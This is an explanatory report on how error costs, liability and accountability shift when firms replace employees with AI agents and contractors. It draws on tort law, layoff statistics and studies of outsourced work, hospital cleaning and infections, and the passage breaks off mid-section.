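# Who Bears the Losses When Firms Replace Employees with AI Agents and Contractors

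## The parties, the losses and the move away from employees

Large companies have outsourced much more of their work over the past forty years, and in the mid-2020s they began giving tasks to AI agents as well. An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that carries out tasks with little step-by-step human direction. For example, it can read a complaint, look up the order, decide whether the customer is owed money and send the payment. Agents make mistakes, as employees do, but a different party may have to pay for those mistakes. An employer generally has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employer itself was not at fault (vicarious liability). A firm that no longer has employees doing the work can try to argue that somebody else should pay.

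### A refund desk and its mistakes

The refund desk at a hypothetical online travel company makes 200,000 decisions a year and gets 1% of them, or 2,000, wrong. Each mistake causes an average loss of $300 in bank charges, replacement tickets at higher fares and hours on the phone. The error cost, meaning the total loss regardless of who bears it, is therefore $600,000 a year. This excludes the refund itself, because a wrong decision only moves that money between the company and the customer.

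The company's own clerks ran the desk for years. The company now licenses an AI agent to do most of their work, which makes it the deploying firm. The vendor is the business that sells or licenses the agent, whether or not it also built the underlying AI model. The contractor is an outside call center that takes the cases the agent cannot settle. The remaining workers are the few clerks who stay to check samples and approve large refunds. Customers suffer most of the harm, but other outsiders can be harmed too, such as a hotel whose booking the agent cancels by mistake. The companies' insurers have promised to cover some kinds of loss but not others.

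Every dollar of the $600,000 lands on one of them:

L = F + V + C + W + I + U

L is the total loss. The deploying firm bears F, the vendor V, the contractor C, the remaining workers W and the insurers I. W can include unpaid hours spent fixing problems or a lost bonus. U is the loss that customers and other outsiders never recover from anyone. The split below is also invented, but it shows what the equation allows.

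| Who bears the loss | Clerks, 1% wrong | Agent and contractor, 1% wrong | Agent and contractor, 1.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying firm | $360,000 | $150,000 | $225,000 |
| Vendor | – | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| Contractor | – | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| Remaining workers | – | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Insurers | – | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Customers and other outsiders | $240,000 | $350,000 | $525,000 |
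| Total | $600,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |

When the agent takes over from the clerks at the same error rate, the firm's own bill falls by $210,000. Even if mistakes rise by half, the firm pays $135,000 less than it did with clerks. Both cases would look like improvements to someone who saw only the firm's accounts.

The split also affects how many mistakes there are. Suppose a second check on doubtful cases would cost $120,000 a year and catch half of the errors at the 1% desk, preventing $300,000 of losses. The parties as a group would be well ahead. A firm with clerks bears 60% of the losses, so it buys the check because it saves $180,000. If the firm uses the agent instead, it bears only 25% and would save $75,000, which is less than the check costs, so it doesn't buy it.

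The change need not leave customers worse off. An agent that got only 0.5% of decisions wrong would halve the total to $300,000, and with the same split as before, customers would go without $175,000, which is less than they lost under the clerks. An insurer that can estimate its share of the losses will charge the firm for it in next year's premium. Because the total and the way the parties divide it can change separately, a firm can truthfully report that its own losses fell even when the total rose.

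### Owing, paying and answering

This report distinguishes error cost, liability and accountability, which people often use interchangeably. Error cost is the loss itself. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a loss. Accountability means having to explain a decision, correct it and face consequences for it, whether or not money is owed.

A customer who spends an afternoon arguing with the refund agent loses that time even if the refund is granted. In most places no law makes anyone pay for the lost time and no manager will hear of it, so there is an error cost without liability or accountability. Or suppose a court orders the call center to compensate a group of travelers, but the call center has no assets or insurance, which makes it what lawyers call judgment-proof. It is liable, but the travelers are no better off, and the people who ran it may have moved on without explaining anything.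 Accountability can also exist without liability. Suppose one of the remaining clerks signs off a batch of refusals that proves to be wrong. The clerk has to account for it to a manager and loses the supervisor's post, but doesn't owe the customers anything.

The clerk's case is harder to classify because someone did answer for the mistake. But if the clerk had ninety seconds for each file and could not change the agent's settings, the person who answered could not have prevented the mistake. From here on, an accountability gap means a loss for which no party able to prevent it has to answer. Punishing someone who could not have prevented the loss does not close the gap, and neither does an insurance payment if the firm goes on as before.

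### Fissuring

The refund desk's story resembles an older practice that the labor economist David Weil called "fissuring," in which a leading firm shifts employment to outside companies but keeps control of the product and its standards. Samantha Schwartz, a Harvard law student writing for the labor-law site OnLabor, says firms keep this control through restrictive, standardized contract terms. As a result, the company that decides how people work is often no longer their legal employer, so their rights as employees do not apply to it.

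Fissuring usually takes one of three forms. In subcontracting, the lead firm pays another company to do part of the work, and that company may in turn pay a third. In franchising, separate businesses run hotels or restaurants under the lead firm's brand and rules and pay it a share of their revenue. Schwartz argues that labor is the main cost a franchisee can still cut, because the franchisor's contract fixes so much else, and that franchisees frequently violate labor law as a result. In outside staffing, a temp agency or similar company employs people who work under the client's direction. Schwartz also includes supply chains and self-employed people who get work through an app.

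Replacing clerks with a licensed AI agent resembles subcontracting their work. The travel company still writes the refund policy, sets the amount above which a person must approve a refund, and puts its name on the reply, but it no longer employs whoever or whatever makes the decision. It instead has a contract with another business, and that contract may determine in advance who pays for mistakes. Research on outsourced work may therefore help predict where accountability will fail.

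The comparison with subcontracting has two important limits. A contractor is a person or company that can owe money, buy insurance and lose the next contract. An AI agent can't legally do any of these things, so any discipline from the threat of liability has to act on the vendor or the deploying firm. The balance of power may also be reversed. In a fissured industry, the lead firm typically dictates terms to smaller firms that need its business, but a mid-sized travel company that licenses an agent from a large software vendor is more likely to sign the vendor's standard terms. If losses tend to fall on the party with less bargaining power, AI agents could shift back onto the lead firm the losses that subcontracting moves away from it.

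AI also helps firms fissure in the older way, by moving work to outside companies. Controlling work at a distance used to be difficult, and Schwartz argues that monitoring software has made it easy, which lets firms put more kinds of work outside. One example is a Colombia-based call center company whose clients include Amazon, Uber and Apple. It put cameras in the homes of remote workers, and an AI model scans the video for breaches of the work rules and sends screenshots to managers. Some clients had asked for the system, and so shaped the working day of people they did not employ. Schwartz's essay concerns wages and working conditions and relies on examples, so it cannot show that losses from mistakes move in the same way. It does suggest that firms will often use contractors and AI together, as they do at the refund desk.

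### How many jobs

The best-known measure of the change is the monthly tally of job cuts announced by US employers, kept by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts in November, up 71% from October, and 692,510 in the first eleven months of 2026, down 41% from the same months of 2025. Although the total fell, the cuts that employers attributed to AI rose from 54,694 in the first eleven months of 2025, under 5% of the total, to 142,393 in the same months of 2026, or 21% (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

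Even so, 142,393 is fewer than one in a thousand of the jobs on US payrolls. The monthly figures also vary widely. In May employers cited AI for 38,579 of 97,006 cuts, according to a summary of the count published by the exchange operator CME Group (2026). The figure was 10,970 for July and below 9,000 for August, September and October together. In November AI accounted for 28% of the month's cuts, or about 21,000, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). These swings surely reflect the timing of announcements rather than companies dropping AI in August and taking it up again in November. One announcement may explain much of November's rise. Procter & Gamble said that month that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer-products companies led all industries in November with 16,807 cuts, and Ohio, where Procter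 & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier.

A plan that runs to 2030 does not show that a company has already changed who does the work. CME Group (2025) cautions that the count does not separate cuts scheduled soon from cuts scheduled years ahead, or layoffs from jobs left empty when people leave. Employers also supply the reasons recorded in the count. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that nobody has independently measured what drove each cut, and quotes Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, who does not see AI replacing workers on a large scale in the data.

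Classifying job cuts by cause takes judgment even when employers are frank. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for July describes two cases. Visa announced a 7% reduction and tied it to an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, so Challenger classified those cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions in utilization review after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said that AI was replacing its members. Hospital leaders called that misleading and did not make clear which product they were using, and Challenger classified the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a label that covered 20,219 cuts in 2025. The hospital's case looks more like software taking over a particular task, yet only Visa's cuts count toward the AI total.

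Employers also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in the July report that citing AI can win over investors but drive away current and prospective employees. Bussewitz (2026) explains in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* that some of the cuts the press calls AI-related are jobs that companies eliminated to free up money for AI. In those cases AI is the reason for the layoff, but an agent may not have taken over the work.

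New York offers a rough check because its form for announcing mass layoffs has asked employers since March 2025 whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and if so which technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, the National Law Review found, and none reported a layoff related to AI. Underreporting seems likely to explain at least part of this result, given how freely employers elsewhere cite AI to investors. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blames a lack of guidance about what counts and whether employers must answer. Starting in July 2027, California will require employers to give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs, which may produce better figures. But Challenger expects regulation to make companies more careful about what they announce and the effect of AI harder to track.

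National employment figures cannot show how widely firms are replacing employees with AI agents and contractors. US employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported, but unemployment fell to 4%. New claims for unemployment benefits were at their lowest level in decades, according to Horsley and Martin (2026), in *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added*. Falling unemployment and low claims are hard to reconcile with mass replacement, but they are compatible with thousands of refund-desk jobs passing from employees to AI agents or contractors, because 142,393 cuts spread over eleven months would barely show in the national labor market.

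The stated reason for a layoff does not show who does the work afterwards, which is the largest omission for tracing losses. A job cut "because of AI" may now be done by an agent, a contractor abroad or a remaining worker putting in longer hours, and some companies, including Klarna and Ford, have gone back to hiring people where AI fell short. The count can also miss real substitution. If the travel company had outsourced its desk years ago and now replaced the call center with an agent, it would lay off nobody. Any layoffs would happen at the call center and might well be counted under "Loss of Contract", a reason that employers gave for 40,758 cuts through July.

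## How employers answer for employees and why contractors are different

A courier on her rounds for a delivery company runs a red light and injures a cyclist. In the United States, vicarious liability generally lets the cyclist collect from the company if the courier is its employee and committed a legal wrong (here, careless driving) in the course of her work. Careful hiring and good training are not a defense for the company.

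The courier is liable too. Under joint and several liability, the cyclist can collect the full damages from either the company or the courier, though not twice over. The company usually has a right to recover the money from the courier, but *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (Sykes, 1984) cites evidence that employers very rarely use it. The loss therefore tends to stay with the employer or its insurer.

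An employer answers for an employee only if the employee did something wrong. If the courier drove properly and the cyclist swerved into her, the company owes nothing on her account. The limits of "the course of employment" are less clear. *From Fidelity to Precarity* (Westbrook, 2024) traces much of the early American law to the railroads. Courts held railroads liable when an engineer drove on the wrong track and when an employee assaulted a passenger during an argument over the fare. But in 1889 the Supreme Court refused to hold a railroad liable for an employee's fraudulent shipping receipt because it considered the fraud outside the scope of his job, although another court had held a railroad liable for a similar fraud two years earlier.

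Some lawyers objected to making a blameless employer pay for harm an employee caused. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the Supreme Court, thought it offended the "instinct of justice". The usual modern defense depends more on who can prevent the harm and who can pay for it than on who is to blame.

### The contractor rule and its exceptions

If the courier ran her own delivery business, the company that hired her would usually owe the cyclist nothing. Courts distinguish employees from independent contractors mainly by asking whether the firm controls, or has the right to control, how the person does the work. The Second Restatement of Agency, an influential 1958 summary of case law, lists ten considerations, including who supplies the tools, how long the job lasts, whether the firm pays by the hour or by the job, and whether the work is part of the firm's regular business.

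The factors on the list have no set weights, so courts can classify similar workers differently. Sykes cites one truck driver whom a court treated as a contractor because he owned and maintained his truck, and another whom a court treated as an employee because he was on the weekly payroll and the company could fire him at will.

Temporary staff complicate the test because one company employs them and another directs them. Lawyers interviewed by Construction Dive (2025) about injuries on building sites said that the company directing a "borrowed" worker can become the responsible employer. They said that who actually controls the worker matters more than who the contract names as the employer. One of them, Carol Sigmond, said that companies often use this doctrine to move liability to "a basically judgment-proof single-purpose entity". Courts respond by looking at who actually ran the site.

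A firm may have to pay for harm even when the worker who caused it is plainly a contractor. Two of the exceptions that make it liable depend on its own conduct. It can be liable for what happens in any part of the job it keeps control over, and for carelessly picking an incompetent contractor. Judges have disagreed about whether a contractor with no money counts as incompetent. In 1977 a federal appeals court, applying New Jersey law, held that a firm could be liable for hiring a contractor too poor to pay damages, but the same court abandoned that position in 1993 (Brooks 2002, *Liability and Organizational Choice*).

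The exception for inherently dangerous work covers risks that come with the job itself. A firm that hires a contractor to dig beside a highway is liable if the contractor leaves the hole unfenced, but not if a workman putting up the fence drops a hammer on a pedestrian. Courts draw the category fairly narrowly. Brooks notes that they have generally excluded the transport of petroleum, provided the carrier follows customary safety procedures.

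Some duties, which lawyers call nondelegable, stay with the firm no matter who carries them out. One is taking precautions during highway repairs, and California courts have applied the same idea to keeping a car's brakes safe. Contractual duties generally stay with the firm too. If the travel company's terms entitle a customer to a refund, the company still owes it even if the outside call center wrongly refuses it.

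The remaining exception is apparent authority, which applies when a firm leads outsiders to believe that someone can act for it. Westbrook describes an 1883 Arkansas case in which the manager of a butcher's shop agreed to sell hides without authority, then ran off with the buyer's payment. The court held the shop's owner to the sale. If the travel company's website sends a traveler to the call center, and someone there promises a refund that the company's private instructions forbid, the traveler could make a similar argument.

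The contractor rule therefore protects a firm more against claims by strangers, such as the cyclist, than against claims by customers to whom it has made promises. A later section considers whether any of this applies to software.

### Why the employer's money matters

According to Sykes, it sometimes makes little difference whether the law holds the worker or the firm liable. If the courier could pay any judgment in full, and she and the company could bargain at almost no cost, they would agree on who should bear the risk, and the cyclist would get the same amount under either rule. The choice of rule matters when bargaining is costly or the worker cannot pay.

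*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes what happens when the party who causes harm cannot pay for it. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses only $30,000, so that person has no more reason to prevent a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one. Shavell calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full judgment, so the term covers many working businesses as well as people with nothing.

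Suppose a job has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, and a $4,000 precaution would cut that chance to 0.5%. The contractor has $50,000 in assets. Assume for now that nobody has insurance and that whoever is liable must pay whenever the harm occurs, even if they were careful.

| | Everyone affected | Contractor with $50,000 | Solvent employer that is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $10,000 | $500 | $10,000 |
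| Expected loss with the precaution | $5,000 | $250 | $5,000 |
| Saving from the precaution | $5,000 | $250 | $5,000 |
| Saving minus the $4,000 cost | $1,000 | –$3,750 | $1,000 |

The precaution reduces expected harm by more than it costs, and the solvent employer buys it. The contractor would spend $4,000 to save $250, so it skips the precaution. Injured people then bear $9,500 of the $10,000 in expected harm. The contractor would need $800,000 in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

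The problem is smaller when liability depends on carelessness. If skipping the precaution counts as careless and taking it removes all liability, taking the precaution saves the contractor the whole $500 in expected payments, and the assets it needs to have a reason to take it fall to $400,000. Shavell proves the general version of this result. But a contractor with $50,000 skips the precaution under either rule.

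The contractor also has little reason to insure. A fair premium for full cover without the precaution would be $10,000, and 95% of it would go toward damages the contractor could never have paid. If a client or the law required full cover, an insurer that could check for the precaution would charge $5,000 less if the contractor took it, so the contractor would spend the $4,000 to do so. An insurer that couldn't check would charge the same either way, and the contractor, now fully covered, would have even less reason to take the precaution. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements can keep out parties with few assets whose work would be worthwhile.

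Making the employer liable places the risk on someone with money, but employees rarely have $800,000 either, so the employer still has to get them to take care. If it can easily see whether they follow instructions, it can order the precaution and dismiss anyone who ignores the order. Sykes points out that if it can see only some of what they do, it can still use raises and promotions as incentives. A court has less leverage, because a worker who declares bankruptcy can usually shield future wages from the judgment. Large firms can also absorb the cost of an occasional accident more easily than their workers can, since they can spread it over many shareholders or buy insurance at a lower price.

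When nobody in a business pays for the harm it causes, the price of its service leaves out the cost of that harm, and firms also provide too much of the service. Customers could correct this by paying less or going elsewhere if they knew which contractors were careless and unable to pay. Sykes doubts that they often have this information, or that using it is worth the effort when the risk is small.

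Employer liability can also make workers less careful if they know the firm will pay and the firm cannot see what they do or cheaply reward them for care. Sykes gives the example of a rural shop that sells gasoline alongside groceries. Making the oil supplier pay when a customer slips in the grocery aisle would lead to legal bills and inspections of a business the supplier barely deals with, and might make the shopkeeper less careful. The economic case for employer liability is therefore strongest when the firm can influence precautions and its workers cannot pay for the harm.

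### How the control test discourages supervision

Under the control test, it does not matter whether a worker can pay damages. In 1965 a federal appeals court decided the case of a man burned at a Cities Service gas station. The operator had poured gasoline into a hot carburetor, and when the can caught fire he threw it onto the man. According to Sykes, the operator had no apparent training as a mechanic, little if any insurance and no personal assets to pay damages with. He was the eleventh person to run the station in less than seven years, and he filed for bankruptcy about eight months after the accident.

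Cities Service, an oil company, owned the station's land, building and main equipment. It once cut the operator's rent to a dollar a month and later guaranteed his earnings for three months. The court still found that he was an independent contractor because he ran the station day to day, set its hours and hired its attendants, so Cities Service did not have to pay.

Sykes cites a survey of about 60 gas-station cases in which courts treated the operator as a contractor roughly two-thirds of the time. Courts that found evidence of control sometimes pointed to exclusive sales agreements, or even to a contract clause requiring clean restrooms, neither of which has much to do with safe repairs. Sykes would rather courts ask whether the company can cheaply check on safety and whether the operator can pay damages.

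A test based on control also gives the firm a reason not to control the contractor. Suppose the client in the worked example could insist on the $4,000 precaution and check that the contractor took it. If insisting made the client liable for whatever the contractor could not pay, the client would take on $4,750 of expected damages (0.5% of $950,000). The contractor would probably also add the $4,000 to its price. The client avoids both costs by not insisting, although the precaution would have prevented $5,000 of expected harm. Sykes objects to a test based on the contract's terms because a firm can escape liability by agreeing not to control the contractor, even when it could.

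The worry has some basis in actual cases. In a Washington case that Brooks describes, an oil company had given its contractors safety manuals, and the court treated the manuals as important evidence that the company controlled the contractors' training and could be liable for their carelessness. A cautious lawyer might well advise other companies not to share their manuals with contractors. Brooks also cites research by the economist James Rebitzer on petrochemical plants, where liability rules encouraged the major firms to leave the safety training and supervision of some workers to contractors, even though the major firms were often better able to do it themselves.

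A contract that disclaims control is little use to a firm if its managers direct the work anyway, as the lawyers writing on borrowed workers warned. But the test mainly concerns control over how people do the work, so the lead firm in a fissured industry can often specify the result it wants and leave the method to the contractor.

### Evidence that liability moves work

If firms respond to these incentives, risky work should move to companies with little to lose. The best-known test of this, *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990), concerns workplace hazards that cause disease years after exposure. A small company can close before anyone falls ill, and the damages are large enough to be worth avoiding, so a big company can gain by handing the dangerous step in its production to a small one.

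Ringleb and Wiggins used regression analysis to study the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked changes in liability law in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. Brooks quotes their estimate that firms' attempts to escape liability increased the number of small corporations in the country by about 20%.

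That is a very large effect, and the evidence for it is indirect. A rise in the number of small firms does not show that larger firms used to do the same work, or that injured workers later went unpaid. Other things also changed in the 1970s, including federal regulation of workplace safety. Brooks cites a separate study by Jay Barney and colleagues, which similarly found that firms facing more liability for employees' exposure to hazardous materials were more likely to split up their production.

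A later study of pollution supports only part of this account. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares accidental releases of pollution across US states and over time, as states adopted strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for hazardous waste. The new rules reduced the number and severity of releases in estimates that allow for the possibility that pollution problems influenced which states adopted them. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialized in the riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

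Brooks found the opposite of what the outsourcing theory predicts. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress raised shipowners' liability for spills and let states raise it further. Twenty of the 23 coastal states set no limit on what a company might have to pay. Industry groups warned that the big oil companies would leave the shipping to small operators with old ships and few assets. One entrepreneur offered to buy refiners' oil and own it until it reached the refinery, taking on the liability for 10 cents a barrel.

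The big companies did more of their own shipping instead. Their share of the crude oil moved by water within the United States stayed between 27% and 29% from 1982 to 1989, then jumped to 62% in 1990 and was 67% in 1996. The total amount shipped fell over these years, but the companies' own tonnage rose from 52 million tons in 1989 to 110 million in 1990 and was still 86 million in 1996.

Brooks explains this by adding to the judgment-proof problem the chance that the firm will have to pay what its contractor cannot. In his example, an accident costs 1,000 and the contractor has only 500. The firm cannot see how much care the contractor takes, and the contractor takes too little. Contracting out is still more profitable if the firm's chance of having to cover the unpaid part is below 70%. If the accident costs 2,000, that threshold falls to about 57%. Higher damages increase the liability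 the firm can avoid by contracting out, but they also increase what it must pay for a contractor's carelessness if it is held liable.

Oil companies faced a substantial chance of having to pay. Some states made cargo owners liable as well as shipowners, and courts could find that an oil company had kept control. A spill would also damage the company's reputation, whoever operated the tanker.

The tanker figures have weaknesses. The share more than doubled in the year the law passed, which is very fast for an industry that has to arrange ships and crews. A change in how companies reported their shipments could produce the same jump. As a check, Brooks looked up the 1989 share of the 20 largest operators of 1990 and found that it was 38%, compared with 76% in 1990. But the check relies on the same records, and operators chosen for being the largest in 1990 will tend to have a smaller share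 in any other year.

Many of the companies tried to protect their other assets from liability by moving their shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names that did not resemble the parent's. Some rewrote their contracts to push liability onto independent shipowners.

The studies suggest that liability influences what firms keep in-house, and that it can encourage or discourage outsourcing depending on whether claimants can still hold the firm liable for work it contracts out. This can be difficult when a disease appears decades later, because the contractor may be gone and its link to the client hard to prove. It is easier after an oil spill, which is visible at once and soon publicly linked to the oil's owner.

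### Other reasons to use contractors

Firms hire contractors for many reasons unrelated to accidents. A company that needs an electrician twice a year does not need one on the payroll. Small contractors also tend to pay less than large employers, which can make their work cheaper even if nobody is hurt. The construction companies in the Construction Dive feature turned to subcontractors and staffing agencies in 2025 because they could not find enough workers, and they took on extra liability they did not want.

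The oil industry's history supports this reply. Refiners had moved toward independent tankers in the 1970s and 1980s, well before the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Brooks attributes the move to changes in the oil trade, as producers gave up long-term supply contracts and more oil was traded on open markets. Anyone who saw only the growth in outside shipping could have mistaken it for an attempt to avoid liability.

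A contractor with $50,000 will still skip the $4,000 precaution whether its client wanted an electrician, lower wages or a way to avoid paying damages. But a contractor that specializes in the work may find the precaution worth buying. If one $4,000 purchase protects 20 similar jobs, it costs $200 a job, which is less than the $250 it saves the contractor on each.

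## What contracting out did to safety and quality

A contractor with few assets has little reason to pay for precautions, and a client that wants to avoid liability has some reason not to insist on them. If firms act on these incentives, work should become more dangerous or be done less well when it moves to outside companies. Most studies count injuries to workers, which many employers have to record. A smaller group of studies, mainly of hospitals, measures harm to customers, the kind of harm a refund agent would cause.

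### Injuries to contract and temporary workers

The owner of a building site may hire a general contractor, which hires a drywall company, which hires a smaller crew to hang the boards. *Measuring Injuries Along the Subcontracting Chain in the U.S. Construction Industry* (Conner, Purifoy and colleagues, 2024) examines where on such chains people get hurt. It links the government's census of construction businesses to its survey of workplace injuries, using about 18,000 records from 2007, 2012 and 2017.

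Construction businesses near the top of the contracting chain worked mainly for owners and subcontracted part of the work. Those in the middle got work from other contractors and subcontracted some of it, while those at the bottom got most of their work from other contractors and did it themselves. After adjusting for size, state, year, branch of construction and other factors, businesses in the middle had 8% more injuries than those near the top, and those at the bottom had 9% more. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 11% more common at the bottom than near the top. They were 6% more common in the middle, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no difference. Businesses that worked directly for owners and subcontracted almost nothing had about the same injury rates as those near the top.

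US construction recorded 2.4 injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2022, so a 9% difference means roughly one more injury a year for every 460 workers. Part of that difference may reflect the kind of work. One of the study's branches covers both framing, with 7.1 injuries per 100 workers, and roofing, with 3.9, so a framing company could look less safe than a roofing company simply because framing is more dangerous.

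Conner and colleagues also stress that they did not test whether subcontracting makes construction more dangerous overall. If a general contractor hands all its roofing to a roofing company, the falls move to the roofing company's records, but the total may stay the same. On the total, they cite an earlier study of US states from 1977 to 1997, which found that injury rates rose as contractors subcontracted more work relative to what they did themselves. But state averages are a weak guide to what happens on any one site.

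The gap is much larger for temporary workers. In *Temporary Workers at Risk*, Foley (2017) found that temps in Washington State filed about twice as many claims per 100 full-time workers as comparable permanent employees for injuries that made them miss work. Judy Morris found that temps at a medium-sized Midwestern factory had two to three times the injury rate of permanent workers doing similar tasks. According to a research summary from the Upjohn Institute, a center for employment research, the temps' rates were still significantly higher after Morris allowed for injury severity.

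Morris's figures come from one factory. Conner and colleagues found no clear link between a construction company's spending on temps and its injury rate, but temps account for little more than 1% of labor costs in construction, so there may have been too few temps to detect a link.

Mining companies also depend heavily on contractors, who now make up more than half of the mine workforce in Queensland and Western Australia. *Contract labour in mining and occupational health and safety* (Jackson and Quinlan, 2024) reviewed eleven studies that compared contractors' injuries or deaths with those of the mines' own employees. Nine found worse results for contractors or for certain types of contractor.

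### Infections and outsourced hospital cleaning

Contracting out can move losses to customers, which studies of hospital cleaning show more clearly than studies of roofing would. If a cleaner misses a bed rail, the next patient is more likely to get sick than the cleaner, while a roofer who skips a precaution is often the one who falls.

*Superbugs Versus Outsourced Cleaners* (Litwin, Avgar and Becker, 2017) studied *C. difficile* infections in 297 general hospitals in California in 2012. *C. difficile* is a bacterium that causes a bowel infection that can be fatal. It forms spores that survive on floors and equipment. Alcohol hand gel does not kill the spores, but a trained cleaner with the right bleach solution can. The researchers counted only cases that appeared on or after the fourth day of a hospital stay, to leave out patients who arrived infected.

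They measured outsourcing as the share of each hospital's cleaning budget spent on outside services. After adjusting for factors including the hospital's size, its total cleaning budget and how sick its patients were, they predicted about 17 cases a year at a hospital that outsourced no cleaning and about 36 at one that outsourced half.

That doubling exaggerates the difference between employing cleaners and hiring a cleaning company. Litwin and colleagues contacted some of the hospitals and found that those whose cleaners were all employees still spent between 1% and 22% of the cleaning budget on outside services. Hospitals that used only outside cleaners spent between 85% and 97%. Most of the estimated rise from 17 to 36 comes before outside services reach 22% of the budget, a level at which a hospital may still employ all its cleaners. The first row below gives the published comparison,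 and the other two apply the same estimate to more realistic ones.

| Change in the share of the cleaning budget spent on outside services | Increase in predicted *C. difficile* cases |
|---|---|
| From almost nothing to 50% | about 110% |
| From 5% to 90% | about 30% |
| From 22% to 85% | about 13% |

Even 13% would matter for *C. difficile*, which caused 29,000 deaths in the United States in 2011. But a badly run hospital might both outsource its cleaning and let infections spread. Litwin and colleagues checked for this and found that outsourced cleaning wasn't associated with less satisfied patients or with more heart-attack patients returning within 30 days. If outsourcing were just a sign of poor management, hospitals that outsourced their security guards should also have had more *C. difficile*, but they didn't.

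These checks are reassuring, but they can't rule out a problem specific to cleaning. For example, a hospital may have hired an outside company because its wards were already dirty. The estimate also fell by about a third when the researchers added heart-attack readmissions as a measure of care quality, although they had that measure for fewer hospitals.

English hospitals provide similar evidence on MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. *Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence* (Toffolutti, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) covers 126 National Health Service trusts, each of which runs one or more hospitals, from 2010 to 2014. Before any adjustment, trusts with outside cleaners had 2.28 MRSA infections per 100,000 bed-days (a bed-day is one patient in one bed for one day), 56% more than the 1.46 in trusts that employed their own cleaners. Among otherwise similar trusts,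 the difference was 28%, with 1.34 infections against 1.05.

Outside cleaning cost about £236 less per bed a year, not counting the cost of treating infections. David Stuckler, one of the researchers, told Medical News Today that contracting out "may prove to be a false economy" once hospitals count the full costs. The MRSA figures alone do not show this. A trust with 1,000 beds occupied all year would save £236,000 and have about one more MRSA infection, based on the smaller gap in infection rates. That infection would have to cost the trust more than £236,000 to outweigh the saving.

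Dirty wards spread other infections too, and counting those might reverse the result. Patients also bear much of the harm from infections, and that harm doesn't appear in the trust's accounts. A trust that looked only at its own costs could therefore outsource its cleaning and reasonably conclude that it had saved money.

Elkomy, Cookson and Jones (2019), in *Cheap and Dirty*, also found that outside cleaners cost less, but that the hospitals using them were dirtier and infections there were more common. They used data on 130 trusts from 2010–11 to 2013–14 and allowed for lasting differences between trusts, so a trust that was always badly run should not distort the result. However, the two English studies cover nearly the same hospitals and years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data.

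An experiment supports the link between cleaning and infection. In *Measuring the effect of enhanced cleaning in a UK hospital*, Dancer, White and colleagues (2009) gave two matched wards an extra weekday cleaner in turn, for six months each. Toffolutti and colleagues cite the trial's 27% fall in MRSA infections. The trial covered only two wards and tested how much cleaning a ward gets, rather than who employs the cleaner. But trusts with outside cleaners had fewer cleaners per bed, so the amount of cleaning may be part of the explanation.

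### Does contracting out cause the harm?

Firms may contract out the jobs that were already the most dangerous. Jackson and Quinlan describe a 2014 thesis by Buessing on US coal mines, which found that contractors had fewer injuries overall than the mines' own employees after adjusting for other factors, but that contractors who did riskier jobs, such as blasting and construction, had more. Both findings are uncertain because the federal database Buessing used records a contractor's presence at a mine only if an inspector had cited the contractor for a violation.

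Dangerous tasks do not seem to explain the whole gap in injury rates between temps and permanent workers. Foley interviewed injured temps and injured permanent workers in the same industries with similar time in their jobs. *Factors Underlying Observed Injury Rate Differences Between Temporary Workers and Permanent Peers* reports that the temps said they faced hazards less often than the permanent workers did. Yet they were less likely to have received safety training or had their experience checked, and they had less control over their tasks.

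In CDC's *Injury Among Temporary and Permanent Workers in Ohio*, more than 40% of temps said that neither the agency nor the company they worked at had ever given them safety training, compared with 25% of permanent workers. Untrained workers may not recognize hazards, so the temps Foley interviewed could have faced more danger than they reported.

Unreported injuries can bias the results in either direction. Some of the temps Morris studied did not report injuries because they feared losing their jobs, which would make temporary work look safer than it is. But underreporting can also make contractors look worse. One of the mining studies found that a reported accident was 2.8 times as likely to be fatal if it involved a contractor. For example, two groups of workers might each have one death and 99 injuries. If the first group reports everything and the second reports the death but only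 33 of the injuries, a reported accident will seem about three times as likely to be fatal in the second group.

Researchers often don't know how many hours contractors worked. The US mine safety agency does not record contractors' hours at each mine, so a mine that uses many contractors can appear to have a high injury rate only because the records leave out much of the work. Pappas and Mark compiled better figures for ten large underground coal mines and still found higher injury rates among contractors.

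The best causal evidence comes from South Korea. Ha (2021), in *Outsourcing Workplace Safety*, studied a 2017 law that required manufacturers to investigate, report and monitor the working conditions of contract workers who shared a site with their own employees. The law also gave injured contract workers grounds to sue the manufacturer. It applied to workplaces with more than 500 people, so Ha compared those just above the threshold with those just below it, which should otherwise have been similar.

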